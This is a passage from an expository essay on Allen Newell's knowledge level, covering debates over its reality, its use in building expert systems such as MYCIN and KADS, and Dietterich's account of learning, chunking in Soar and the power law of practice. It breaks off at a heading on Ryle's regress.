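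Clancey also predicted that machine learning would never get beyond its state in 1989 until people realised that knowledge is not a substance that can be stored. The field has since gone far beyond that state. His argument fits the fact that today's language models don't hold their knowledge as sentences, but it fits less well with their numerical weights, which are still stored inside the machine. He had a more practical worry about whether interviewers can extract knowledge from experts who have never put it into words.

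### Newell's complaint and two defences

In *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), Newell returned to his claim that the level was not an invention. Basden quotes him as saying that "no one has taken seriously - or even been intrigued with" that proposition. The remark is surprising, since Dennett had questioned the level's autonomy in the title of his commentary and Clancey had written a paper on what sort of thing the level is. But most people who cited Newell simply used the idea, which works much the same for them whether or not the level is real.

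Basden was one of the few who took up the claim that the levels exist. He recalls a colleague who rejected the whole theory of levels as "too essentialist". Basden's main defence is that the theory would be inconsistent without the claim. Newell said that there are several levels, that none of them can be explained away by reducing it to another, and that they are nevertheless related. Basden thinks these statements can all be true only if each level exists.

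Basden adds that researchers can use the claim to test proposed levels. For example, Nick Jennings had suggested a social level above the knowledge level, to describe organisations of agents with obligations to one another. Basden rejects it because an organisation is a collection of agents, just as a string of bits is a collection of bits, and collecting things doesn't produce a new level.

In a companion paper, Basden concedes that Newell never justified the claim and that showing how much depends on it does not justify it either. He looks for a foundation in the work of the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd because he thinks conventional philosophies cannot support the whole theory.

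Basden's own account of levels makes realism harder to defend. He says that a system's creator or user adds meaning in moving from one level to the next, for example by taking the bits 01100001 as the letter *a*. If the meaning comes from a user, the level does too. A realist would do better to say that the rest of the machine determines what the bits mean. If a circuit sends those bits to a printer and the letter *a* comes out, they encode a letter, whatever anyone thinks.

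The same strategy might answer another objection that Basden discusses. Brian Gaines complained that Newell's notions of rationality, goals and knowledge are "circularly derivable from one another". An agent's knowledge is whatever makes its actions rational given its goals, and its goals are whatever makes them rational given its knowledge. The circle breaks only if something outside it connects the agent's states to particular things in the world. Newell called this connection "aboutness". He said that the knowledge level assumes it, and that its explanation lies partly at the symbol level and partly at lower levels. So his realism depends on a theory of symbols that the knowledge level doesn't supply.

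Basden also questions where the level sits. Newell placed it immediately above the symbol level, but neural networks can produce results that are meaningful at the knowledge level without any obvious symbols underneath. The level could therefore be real even if Newell was wrong about its position. Young and West report that Newell later used "symbol" for anything that lets one part of a system access information held in another. Many networks might fit this broader definition, though it also rules out fewer systems.

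Young and West defend the reality of the knowledge level differently, by reading Newell as a pragmatist in the tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce and William James. For such pragmatists, the reality of something lies in its practical effects. Knowledge has many, such as buildings that began as blueprints and patients who survive because of medical discoveries. Young and West compare knowledge to gravity, which is invisible but moves objects.

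Dennett could accept all of those examples, because he too thinks that ascribing knowledge works. Young and West also say that Newell counts as real whatever helps us achieve our goals. That would make the navigator's sphere of stars real and the knowledge level dependent on human purposes, which Newell was trying to deny.

### What each side would have to show

Newell's supporters need to say what behaviour would show that a system has no knowledge level before they fit an ascription to it. They could also have several observers watch different samples of an agent's behaviour and check whether their ascriptions predict the same next actions. If the agent is a program, they could look inside it too. Suppose a robot cat stores the information that lasagne is food, and an engineer deletes it. If the robot then ignores lasagne but still eats meat loaf, the ascription has identified something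 in the machine that affects its behaviour. Newell would agree that the stored item is still not the knowledge itself.

Anyone who follows Dennett in treating the knowledge level as an observer's description must explain why people so often agree about what a stranger knows and wants. A shared way of thinking may account for some of the agreement, but it doesn't explain why the stranger then does what they expect. The best evidence for this view would be two conflicting ascriptions that predict an agent's behaviour equally well in every situation, including untried ones. Garfield is not such a case, because ascribing hunger to him and ascribing fear lead to different predictions when the plate of lasagne is across the room.

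Clancey would have to show that two observers can study the same agent in the same surroundings, describe it as knowing incompatible things, and both be right because their purposes differ. He would also have to explain the robot cat. If deleting one of its stored items removes one piece of the knowledge ascribed to it and leaves the rest, then at least some knowledge-level descriptions correspond to mechanisms in the agent, and he would need a reason to think people are different.

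## How did builders of expert systems use the knowledge level?

Builders of expert systems could use the knowledge level without deciding whether it is real. They took from Newell the rule that they should describe what the expert knows before choosing a notation for the program.

Lecoeuche, in *The Knowledge Level Hypothesis*, credits Clancey with first showing that this was useful. In *Notes on "Heuristic Classification"* (1993), Clancey recalled that Newell's 1980 address had impressed on him and his colleagues the need to describe a program's concepts rather than its rules or frames. There was also commercial pressure, because Clancey was working with Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems, and its customers wanted to know how those tools compared with the competition. They couldn't tell from the label "rule-based" what problems a program could solve, and "diagnosis"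 was too vague because programs can diagnose in very different ways. In late 1983 Clancey wrote a memo there about how to teach knowledge engineering, the craft of building such systems, which grew into the paper *Heuristic Classification* (Clancey, 1985).

### Six rules and three steps

Clancey's main example was MYCIN, the program for diagnosing infections. Suppose a blood test shows that a patient has few white cells. Written out as rules, the reasoning that Clancey traced looks like this:

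| Rule | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| If an adult's white cell count is below 2,500, the count is low | Turns a number into a description |
| If the count is low, the patient has leukopenia | Applies a definition |
| If the patient has leukopenia, the patient is immunosuppressed | Moves to a broader category |
| If the patient is immunosuppressed, the patient is a "compromised host", with weakened defences | Moves to a broader category |
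| If the patient is a compromised host, suspect a Gram-negative infection | Jumps from a kind of patient to a kind of disease |
| If the infection is Gram-negative, consider *E. coli* | Moves to a narrower category |

(Gram-negative bacteria are those that do not hold a certain laboratory stain. *E. coli* is one of them.)

All six rules have the same if-then form, but Clancey saw three kinds of step in them. The first four rules *abstract* the data, turning a laboratory result into a general description of the patient. The fifth *matches* that description to a class of diseases, and the sixth *refines* the class to a particular disease.

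Programs usually treat abstraction as certain, since leukopenia is by definition a low white cell count. The fifth rule is a heuristic, or rule of thumb, because a patient with weak defences may have some other infection. The program therefore needs more evidence, such as the shape of bacteria grown from a sample.

A heuristic links a premise to a conclusion without stating what connects them. For example, a geologist who sees the flowers called goldfields may infer that there is serpentine rock underneath. Clancey supplied the missing explanation, which is that serpentine has nutrients that help goldfields grow. Leaving this out saves a program some searching, but the rule can fail where the unstated connection doesn't hold. It is also impossible to tell from the rule alone whether its author omitted the explanation or never knew it.

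Clancey found the same pattern, sometimes with a step missing, in ten programs built from rules, one built from frames and one written directly in the language Lisp. Among other things, these programs located faults in circuits and chose ways to analyse the structure of an aircraft wing. Since the pattern also appeared in programs without rules, it could hardly be a by-product of using rules.

The analysis could also expose confusion in a program's design. GRUNDY, a program that acted as a librarian, might classify a reader who watched no television as an educated person and recommend books with an intelligent main character. It stored "likes fast plots" as part of its stereotypes of people, although a fast plot is a feature of a book. One aim of the program was to learn better stereotypes. When Clancey separated the descriptions of people from the descriptions of books, he saw that GRUNDY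 should also learn better ways to describe books. He took this as a reason to analyse knowledge before representing it.

Clancey recommended that the builder of a new system start by listing the possible solutions, the data and the categories in between. The builder then sorts the links into definitions, kinds and heuristics, and draws a diagram with the kinds arranged vertically and the heuristics running across. The builder translates the diagram into a programming language only after completing these steps.

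A program that uses heuristic classification can only select from solutions that someone has listed in advance. A program that has to put together a new solution, such as a design for a lift, needs a different method. Clancey insisted that classification was a way of solving problems, not a kind of problem, since a program might diagnose either by selecting a known disease or by constructing a model of what has gone wrong in the body. In 1993 he listed confusing the method with a kind of problem as one of the ways people had misread his paper.

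### Methods that builders could reuse

Abstracting, matching and refining can also be used outside medicine. Studer, Benjamins and Fensel, in *Knowledge Engineering*, a survey of the field, call this kind of general pattern a problem-solving method. It specifies which inferences a program makes, in what order, and what role each piece of knowledge plays in them. In their medical example, the program abstracts a temperature of 41°C to "high temperature", matches that to "infection", and refines the infection to influenza. Someone building a program for car repair could keep the same roles and fill them with facts about dim headlights and flat batteries.

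A program called VT, which configured lifts, used a method for constructing solutions called propose-and-revise. The program proposes a value for one part of the design, checks it against the constraints, and applies a fix if it breaks one. VT's builders used a tool called SALT, in which an expert filled in forms for these three kinds of knowledge: proposals, constraints and fixes. One proposal sets the width of a part beside the door, if the door opens from the centre:

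width = (platform width − opening width) / 2

For a platform 200 centimetres wide and an opening of 100 centimetres, the answer is 50 centimetres. The form also has a space for the reason, which here is that such doors look best in the middle of the platform. The method also works as a questionnaire, because the builder can see which kinds of knowledge to ask for and which are still missing.

It was harder to decide which method suited a new problem. Studer and colleagues wrote that nobody had a well-defined set of features for matching tasks to methods. Tools like SALT also had one method built in, so they were a poor starting point for problems that needed several.

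### The layers of KADS

MYCIN's rules mixed facts about the causes of disease with advice on procedure, such as to consider common causes first. This made large sets of rules hard to maintain. KADS, a methodology that researchers at the University of Amsterdam and their partners developed from the 1980s, separates the two in what it calls a model of expertise. The version in its successor, CommonKADS, has three layers. In the infection case they might contain the following:

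| Layer | What it describes | Infection case |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The facts and categories of the subject | Leukopenia is a low white cell count; *E. coli* infection is a kind of Gram-negative infection |
| Inference | The basic steps of reasoning and the roles that facts play in them | Abstract patient data; match the result to a disease class; refine the class |
| Task | The goals and the order of the steps | To diagnose, abstract first, then match, then refine; consider common diseases before rare ones |

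The original KADS also had a strategy layer for planning which tasks to carry out. Besides the model of expertise, CommonKADS has five models that describe the organisation that will use the system, its tasks, the agents who carry them out, how those agents communicate, and the design of the software.

Schreiber and Wielinga, two of the researchers behind CommonKADS, describe three stages of building a model: identification, specification and refinement. During specification, the builder may start from the inferences or work on the domain and task layers in parallel, depending on the template chosen for the type of task. They warn that there is no single correct model and no best way to build one. Two engineers may therefore produce different models of the same expertise. That fits Clancey's later view that knowledge-level descriptions depend on the observer, but it doesn't refute Newell,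 since two different descriptions of the same thing can both be accurate.

### The structure that Newell left out

Newell's agent has a single body of knowledge, not divided into layers, and one principle applies to all of it. Clancey noticed in 1985 that his own approach differed from Newell's. Newell wanted a knowledge-level description to cover everything that follows from what a system knows. Clancey instead specified the kinds of situation and solution that the program recognises, and how it gets from one to the other.

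Walter Van de Velde later called the resulting procedure a "two step rationality". As Lecoeuche explains it, the builder first gives the knowledge a structure, such as the three steps of heuristic classification and a list of possible diseases. The second step is to fill this structure with knowledge, and the finished system solves problems only within that structure.

Lecoeuche objected that such models are not truly at the knowledge level, because they mix knowledge with decisions about how to organise and use it. If the structure doesn't suit the problem, the system will fail even with enough knowledge. Suppose a program stores the facts that a certain drug lowers the white cell count and that the patient is taking it. These facts suggest an explanation other than infection. But if the program's list of solutions contains only infections, it can't give that answer.

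Lecoeuche reads Newell fairly, but the objection counts against some layers more than others. The fact that *E. coli* infection is a kind of Gram-negative infection is about disease, however a program stores it. The order in which a program abstracts, matches and refines is closer to what Newell called access, which he assigned to the symbol level.

Lecoeuche still thought the models useful, because they replace the vague principle of rationality with definite procedures, such as generating possible answers and testing each one. But he objected that builders seldom wrote down the assumptions behind the structure or made them available to the program. In the example, the program cannot detect that its list is too short. Lecoeuche concluded that a truly competent system would need knowledge about the first step as well as the second.

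Most builders applied the definition less strictly. Uschold (1998), in *Knowledge level modelling*, set out to record how people in the field used their terms. Nothing written down can be at the knowledge level if Newell is read literally, because any notation is already a representation. In practice, people used "knowledge-level model" for both the ideas and the document describing them. Uschold's only firm requirement was that concerns about implementation had not influenced the model. He added that it rarely matters whether a model qualifies, and that its purpose deserves more attention.

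### The interaction problem

In a paper for the 1986 Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop in Banff, Canada, Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran argued that the right way to represent knowledge depends on the problem it will help to solve and on the method of reasoning. This *interaction problem* counts against a hope that builders might draw from a model that keeps facts apart from methods, namely that they could write down the facts of a subject once and use them for every task. Take the fact that a car's fuel pump supplies the engine. Diagnosis needs a rule that links a symptom to a possible cause, such as "if the engine turns over but won't start, check the pump", while design needs a requirement that the pump deliver enough fuel at full power.

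Chandrasekaran's solution was a set of "generic tasks", each with its own method and its own form of knowledge. *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* describes one of them, hierarchical classification. The program checks whether a broad class fits the case and, if it does, moves on to the narrower classes below it. A doctor might similarly establish that a patient has a liver disease before asking which one.

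In *Responses to "Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems"*, Yumi Iwasaki, Richard Keller and Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford thought the approach would waste a great deal of work. A car maker would need one collection of knowledge for design and another for diagnosis, though both would contain largely the same knowledge about cars. They proposed a single large knowledge base from which programs could generate specialised versions. Basic thermodynamics, for instance, applies to refrigerators, air conditioners and power plants. But they conceded that it may be impossible to represent knowledge without assumptions about its use, and asked only that builders make those assumptions as explicit as possible.

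Chandrasekaran's group later changed the scheme, because each generic task had tied a type of problem to a single way of solving it. In the revised version, diagnosis is a task that several methods can perform, and each method divides it into smaller tasks. Fensel and Groenboom, in *A software architecture for knowledge-based systems*, went further and separated a system into a task definition, a problem-solving method, a model of the domain and an "adaptor" to fit them together. In the car example, an adaptor might turn the general fact about the pump into a link from symptom to suspect. This design confines translation to one component, but it doesn't remove the interaction problem. In 1998, Uschold still listed how much the problem limits reuse as an important issue.

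Newell could accept that the form of knowledge depends on its use, since form belongs to the symbol level. He would have more trouble if the content also depended on use, because then nobody could describe what an expert knows without first choosing a task. The fuel pump example doesn't show that content depends on use, because the mechanic and the designer rely on the same fact, and each could work out the other's version of it with enough general knowledge about engines. But in practice, a builder who has only diagnosis in mind will leave out much of what a designer needs.

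### Sticklen's objections

Jon Sticklen wanted a firmer link between AI theory and working systems, and he thought Newell's hypothesis needed an extension. The complaints were that a knowledge-level description cannot represent control, meaning which piece of knowledge an agent uses when; that it may be computationally inadequate, so that no program could work out its consequences in a reasonable time; that it predicts behaviour poorly; and that it gives an engineer no guidance on how to build the system. In response, Sticklen proposed the "Knowledge Level Architecture Hypothesis", which added control to the description.

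In *On problems with the knowledge level perspective* (1990), Schreiber, Akkermans and Wielinga rejected all four complaints, partly on general grounds and partly from their experience with KADS. They considered Sticklen's extension unnecessary and in some respects unwanted.

KADS offers an answer to most of the complaints. Its task layer describes control without any programming detail, and considering common diseases first is arguably part of what a doctor knows. A problem-solving method restricts the search, which makes the computation more manageable, though it doesn't guarantee a fast program. An engineer can also give the software the same structure as the model, which provides some guidance on building it. KADS is weakest on prediction, because its models are meant to produce results like an expert's, not to copy the expert's thinking. A model may therefore predict the diagnosis without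 predicting how the doctor reaches it or how long that takes.

These answers are a better defense of KADS than of Newell's hypothesis, because they rely on layers and methods that Newell's agent doesn't have. Anyone who accepts them has conceded much of Sticklen's case against the original hypothesis.

### Did the method help?

In 1985 Clancey admitted that the practical benefits of heuristic classification were still promises. Nobody had yet shown that thinking in those terms made it easier to choose problems or build new systems. By 1993 he thought other researchers had gone well beyond those promises, with a second generation of languages and tools. The tools are evidence that builders found the idea attractive, but not that it saved them work.

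Some expert-system methods were reused. Clancey's group separated the diagnostic procedure in NEOMYCIN, a medical program that followed MYCIN, from its medical facts to produce HERACLES, a general tool for heuristic classification. This shows that a method can be detached from its subject. Whether doing so saves effort also depends on how much work it takes to fit the method to each new subject, and Uschold cautions that reuse can take considerable effort at first.

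Jean-Marc David, of Laboratoires de Marcoussis in France, gave a more practical report in one of the responses to Chandrasekaran. He had worked on DIVA, an expert system that diagnoses faults in large rotating machines from their vibrations. DIVA has three main tasks, which are to gather and abstract the data, recognise the type of situation, and make the diagnosis. Including subtasks, there are around 20. David reported that this structure made it clear what knowledge was still missing, made the system easier to debug, check and maintain, and let DIVA explain its strategy to users. But he had no version of DIVA built without such a structure to compare it with. He also linked the easier maintenance to ordinary software engineering, where dividing a large program into parts with clear jobs usually helps. So it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from describing knowledge and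 how much from good programming practice.

The Sisyphus projects of the 1990s came closer to a comparison, because they gave different research groups the same problem. One project's problem was resource allocation, which the entry *A Situated Classification Solution of a Resource Allocation Task* solved by classification, in a visual language that left the whole solution open to inspection. According to the entry, such problems tend to have either no solution or far too many possibilities to search, and a small change in the constraints can move them from one state to the other. People cope by reformulating the problem, so the entry recommends programs that produce partial solutions and show what is blocking a full one. That leaves much of Van de Velde's first step, deciding on the structure of the problem, to the person using the program.

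Sisyphus let researchers compare their models. To find out whether modelling first was worth the effort, they would also have needed teams that wrote rules from the start, and a record of how long each team took.

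## What changes at the knowledge level when a skill improves with practice?

A KADS model describes what an expert knows at one moment, but expertise takes years of practice, and Newell's address did not discuss learning. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked what happens to a program's knowledge-level description as the program improves. He found that some programs got much better without gaining any new knowledge, while others learned things that the principle of rationality could not predict.

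Dietterich soon rewrote the article completely because he found parts of it imprecise. The new version, the chapter with the example of Garfield raiding the refrigerator, has more precise definitions and simpler examples.

### Giving the learner unlimited time

A system is *predictable at the knowledge level* if an observer can predict its behaviour using the principle of rationality. Learning is harder to define, because the observer can easily underestimate what the system already knew. A chess player with ten seconds to move may miss a win she would have found in an hour, so judging her by that one move would underestimate her knowledge.

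Dietterich therefore imagines giving the system unlimited time and memory before each choice, and ascribes knowledge to it based only on what it then does. He calls the result the *computational-closure* description. Nobody can carry out this test, but a programmer can often tell from a program's code whether more time would change its choices. Under this description, two programs that would eventually make the same choices have the same knowledge, even if one takes far longer to make them.

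A program *learns at the knowledge level* if its unlimited-time description changes.

### Boxes, Homer and a small red square

One of Dietterich's cases is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, though slowly. Suppose someone shows it a safe example, in which the top object has volume 3 and density 2 and the bottom one has volume 5 and density 4. The program proves from its theory that this is safe, and then keeps only the facts that the proof needed. It ends up with a general rule that *x* can go on *y* if

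volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < volume(*y*) × density(*y*)

In the example, 6 is less than 20. From then on, the program just multiplies and compares, which is much faster. The example only helped it find a proof worth saving. The program learned nothing at the knowledge level, because with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before it saw the example.

The next case is Prolog, a programming language that answers questions from stored facts and rules. A user enters the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Socrates is a man. Prolog answers yes when asked if Socrates is mortal. It answers no when asked the same about Homer, which Dietterich takes to mean that it doesn't know. The user then enters the fact that Homer is a man, and the answer changes to yes. No amount of computing would have produced that answer earlier, so Prolog has learned at the knowledge level. An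 observer who knows what the user typed can predict all three answers.

ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects from examples. In Dietterich's session, each object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square.

1. The user presents a small red square and labels it pretty. ID3 now classifies every object as pretty, including a large black circle.
2. The user presents a large black square and labels it ugly. ID3 now classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly, so the large black circle has become ugly.

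ID3's knowledge has changed, but the principle of rationality could not have predicted how. The second example contradicted ID3's belief that everything was pretty, and the principle gives no unique prediction for an agent with contradictory knowledge. An observer can explain the first step by supposing that ID3 knew from the start that either everything was pretty or everything was ugly, but this doesn't help explain the second step.

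The explanation is in the code of ID3, which sorts objects by a series of tests, called a decision tree, and favours the smallest tree that fits its examples. A single example needs no test, but two examples with different labels need one, and ID3 happened to test colour. Testing size would have given an equally small tree, but it would have labelled a large red circle ugly, while the colour test labels it pretty.

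The 1986 article gives a more realistic case, AQ11, another program of this type, which worked out rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To describe this as logical deduction, an observer would have to say that AQ11 already knew something about soybeans, and would have to invent more such knowledge for every new subject. Dietterich called this "absurd". He allowed one exception, which Benjamin Grosof had pointed out to him. If the agent knows that the right rule is on some finite list, it can use the examples to cross rules off the list until one is left, which is ordinary deduction.

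Dietterich ended up with three classes of learning.

| Class | Example | Predictable at the knowledge level? | Does its knowledge change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | Box-stacking program | Yes | No |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Prolog | Yes | Yes |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | ID3 | No | Yes |

### The grandmaster who learned nothing

On these definitions, practice that makes someone faster or more fluent doesn't change the knowledge-level description. A child who knows how to add and drills sums for a month has the same description at the end. Learning from examples does change the description, but nobody can work out the change from the description itself. If a mushroom picker has seen a hundred mushrooms and been told which were poisonous, an observer who knows about all hundred still can't deduce how she will judge an unfamiliar one.

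The rules of chess settle the best move in every position, so a beginner with unlimited time could work it out. A grandmaster's years of study therefore count only as symbol-level learning. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying" and proposed treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search through every possible game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and it learns at the knowledge level because it grows with study.

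The split preserves the intuition that grandmasters know more than beginners, but it makes whether someone has learned anything depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. Dietterich accepted this. Even a simple memory unit learns at the knowledge level if the boundary is small enough, and nothing does if the boundary includes the whole universe. The grandmaster as a whole person has still learned nothing at the knowledge level. It might be better to conclude that a description based on unlimited time isn't much use for chess, since no player comes close to fitting it.

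Assuming unlimited time also ignores the time limits on physical skills. A tennis player has well under a second to return a fast serve, so someone who needs an hour to calculate the perfect return can't return it. Newell's agent has a set of possible actions as well as knowledge and goals, and practice can add an action to the set. So the knowledge-level description of the tennis player changes even if she learns nothing new about tennis.

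### The power law of practice

Psychologists have a formula for how people speed up. The power law of practice is

T = aN^(−b)

where T is the time that the task takes on the Nth trial, a is the time on the first trial, and b sets how quickly the time falls. Take b = 0.3 as an illustration. Ten times as many trials then cut the time roughly in half, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A task that takes eight seconds at first takes about four on the tenth trial, two on the hundredth and one on the thousandth, an eighth of the original time. Taking logarithms gives log T = log a − b log N, so the results fall on a straight line if both axes of the graph are logarithmic.

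Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, traced the power law of practice to a 1926 study and believed it held for the full range of human tasks. They pointed out that AI research on learning usually stopped once a program had a correct method, whereas people go on improving long after they can do a task "perfectly".

Their main example was an experiment by Robert Seibel with ten lights, each with its own button. On each trial some of the lights come on, and the participant presses the matching buttons. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 patterns, leaving out the one with no lights on. Response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. This improvement is close to a pure case of symbol-level learning, since anyone who understands the instructions already knows the right response to all 1,023 patterns.

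Rosenbloom and Newell attributed the speed-up to *chunking*. A person first handles each light and button separately. When two patterns come up one after the other, she may store them together as a chunk, which takes less time to process than its parts. Chunks then combine into larger chunks. A particular pattern of eight lights comes up far less often than a pattern of two, so the larger chunks are less useful and the gains shrink.

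Rosenbloom and Newell built a working model of this, but it took so much computation that they tried it on only nine trials, with five lights. For longer practice they used a simpler simulation, which allowed 13 processing cycles for each trial and 31 more for each pattern used. A trial with five separate patterns therefore took 168 cycles, and a trial with one large chunk took 44. If the simulation had stored a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered the whole task within four passes through the 1,023 patterns. They made it store one only 1 per cent of the time, and its times over 72,633 trials then followed a power law. Because they chose the 1 per cent rate to slow the simulation down, that rate is not evidence about how fast people learn, and the shape of the curve was better evidence.

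### Is it really a power law?

That shape is now in doubt. The main rival is an exponential law,

T = c + de^(−kN)

where c is the fastest time the person will ever reach. Each trial removes the same fraction of the time still to be saved. Under a power law, that fraction gets smaller as practice goes on.

Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) argue in *Refining the Law of Practice* that the early support for the power law came from averaging people together, and that an exponential law describes individuals better. To see how averaging could have this effect, suppose Ann and Ben both start eight seconds above their best possible times. Ann halves her gap every ten trials and Ben halves his every hundred. Their average gap shrinks by 28 per cent over the first ten trials. After a hundred trials Ann has almost nothing left to gain, so the average mostly reflects Ben, and it shrinks by only 7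 per cent over the next ten. The average curve flattens much as a power law does, although each person's gap shrinks by a constant percentage per trial.

Anderson (1999) listed two more objections to the power law from other researchers. Most attempts to fit it had left out the fastest possible time, and including that time may favour the exponential law. The power law is also at best approximate for tasks in which people change strategy partway through. Both laws assume that the gains shrink steadily, which isn't always true. In most of the types of experiment that Evans and colleagues examined, the results supported a *delayed* exponential law.

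None of this affects Dietterich's classes, because no version of the curve depends on what the learner knows. It matters more for chunking, because Rosenbloom and Newell had argued that a law found everywhere probably had a single mechanism behind it. If individuals don't follow that law, chunking could still be how people speed up, but we would lose one of the main reasons for thinking so.

### What chunking adds to Soar

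In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) made chunking a general learning mechanism for Soar. Suppose that Soar can't decide between two moves in a sliding-tile puzzle, and a search under a subgoal shows that the left one is better. Chunking works backwards through the rules that led to this conclusion to find which facts about the original position it depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule that prefers the left move. If a tile in the far corner made no difference, the new rule ignores it, so the rule also applies to positions where only that tile is different. The next time such a position comes up, Soar moves left without searching.

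This is much like what the box-stacking program does. Dietterich concluded that chunking on its own guarantees only symbol-level learning, because it stores the results of computations that Soar could have carried out anyway. Rosenbloom and colleagues largely agreed, since they held that Soar's search could eventually retrieve anything it knew. But they described an important exception, in which Soar takes in instructions for a new task in simple English and chunking can then store knowledge that search could never have found. Soar then learns as Prolog does when given the fact about Homer.

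### Practice with feedback

It seems natural to reply that practice does add knowledge, since people usually find out how they did. Dietterich's own definitions support this. In the later version, a system learns at the knowledge level exactly when it receives information from its environment that changes what it would do. An archer who sees her arrows drifting left in a side wind learns in this sense, because she then aims further to the right and could not have worked out how far by thinking alone. The lights in Seibel's experiment are also information, but they don't change which buttons a participant would press for a given pattern if she had unlimited time.

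(The 1986 article disagreed about the need for information from outside. It imagined a program that generates random sentences and believes any that are consistent with what it already believes. In the later version, a source of randomness counts as an input.)

Watching an expert can also add knowledge. LEAP, a program that learned to design computer chips, could produce every legal design from the start. From examples of design steps, it learned to prefer those steps to other legal ones, on the assumption that they were good as well as legal. Its theory of legal designs did not imply this assumption, which is the same one an apprentice makes in copying a master.

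A single skill can involve both sorts of change. Anderson (1982) thought that a reasonable level of skill takes at least 100 hours to reach. In his account, a learner starts with facts and gradually compiles them into procedures. Several steps merge into one, and facts that the learner used to look up become part of the procedure. These changes may do no more than save time. But Anderson also described later processes that widen or narrow the range of situations in which the learner applies a procedure. If these lead her to do something she would not have done before, even with unlimited time to think, her knowledge has changed.

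Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, made a similar reply in defense of Soar. Suppose that a system believes that dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed that explanation before hearing about Fred, but it had no reason to believe the explanation until then, so the example adds a belief.

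They also had Soar learn what makes an object "good" in an artificial task.

| Example | Good? | What "good" could still require |
|---|---|---|
| Large square on wheels | Yes | Any combination of this object's features, or of broader categories such as "mobile" and "polygon" |
| Large ellipse on tracks | Yes | Mobile or not, any shape, large or any size |
| Large stationary rectangle | No | Mobile, any shape, large or any size |

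The intended answer was "mobile, with any shape and size". Soar has learned that good objects must be mobile, but its examples don't yet show whether they must also be large, because every example was large.

This may not be an example of the learning that Dietterich said the knowledge level could not predict, although Rosenbloom and Aasman called it a compelling one. Soar chose from a finite set of possible definitions and eliminated them one by one, which is very close to Grosof's exception. An observer who ascribed to Soar the knowledge that "good" had one of those definitions could have predicted most of what it learned.

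Their account of belief raises a deeper problem. They wrote that, in the extreme, a system could start out able to generate every possible piece of knowledge while believing none of it, and then learn anything by coming to believe the right pieces. If unbelieved possibilities counted as knowledge, such a system would know everything from the start and never learn. So the reply works only if knowledge means what an agent is prepared to act on. Newell defined knowledge this way, but his definition doesn't specify how much evidence an agent needs before it acts.

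By 2022, Soar no longer relied on chunking alone. It had separate ways of learning facts and episodes, as well as reinforcement learning, in which rewards adjust numbers attached to the possible moves. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* describes these numbers as the future reward Soar can expect from a move in the current situation. They let Soar learn directly from feedback that its existing knowledge doesn't imply.

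### How could anyone predict what a learner will conclude?

Dietterich saw two ways to deal with learners like ID3. One was to extend the principle of rationality with a theory of plausible inference, which would determine what an ideal agent should believe after seeing examples. An observer could then predict the mushroom picker's verdict by working out which conclusion is most plausible given her hundred mushrooms.

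Probability theory was the best tool available for this, but Dietterich doubted that anyone could assign the probabilities without first choosing a vocabulary, and vocabulary belongs to the symbol level. ID3's preference for small trees also depends on the choice of vocabulary. "Red things are pretty" is a simple rule only because ID3 has a feature for colour. If it had a single feature for "red circle or black square" instead, the same rule would take more questions to state.

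The other way was to give up on a method that is rational everywhere, and to ask in which environments a given method works well. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, published in 1984, does this mathematically. It asks for a high probability that the learner's rule is nearly right. Suppose that the right rule is one of H possible rules, and that the learner picks any rule that fits all of its examples, which arrive at random. A standard result in this theory is that

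m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to make the error rate at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Dietterich's objects come in eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into pretty and ugly. For a 95 per cent chance of an error rate no higher than 10 per cent, 86 examples are enough. If exactly one feature decides what is pretty, there are only six possible rules, and 48 examples give the same guarantee. The reduction comes entirely from this assumption about the world, and the guarantee for 48 examples no longer holds if the world is more complicated.

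Dietterich noted that researchers had explored this second approach in much greater depth, mostly by trying learning methods on test problems. He also expected a method that did well in one field to do badly in others. Newell's principle, by contrast, is supposed to apply to any agent in any environment.

Some evidence from human practice suggests that the surroundings can't be left out. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) reports a study of people learning a simple assembly task over a relatively long period. The power law was only a first approximation to their times, which included slumps and breakthroughs. One slump was traced to a mismatch between the person's level of skill and the environment in which they were using it, so an observer would need to know about both to predict such a slump.

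## Does know-how that cannot be put into words count as knowledge in Newell's sense?

Much of what people learn by practice is hard to describe. An experienced cyclist can take a corner safely, but if a beginner asks how, she will probably say something like "you just lean". She may still know how to take the corner by Newell's definition, which doesn't require an agent to be able to state what it knows. He defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour.

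Newell seems to have intended knowledge to include know-how that cannot be put into words. In one footnote, he set aside the philosophical idea that a rational agent must be able to give reasons for what it does. In another, he remarked that observers can usefully describe some animals at the knowledge level, although animals can't state anything.

Tacit knowledge easily counts as knowledge in Newell's sense, but it is harder to decide what knowledge an observer should ascribe to a cyclist. If the cyclist knows a fact, such as how sharply to turn at a given speed, then on Newell's account the cyclist also knows whatever follows from that fact and can use it for any goal, including answering questions. Philosophers were arguing about whether know-how consists of facts long before Newell's address.

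### Ryle's regress

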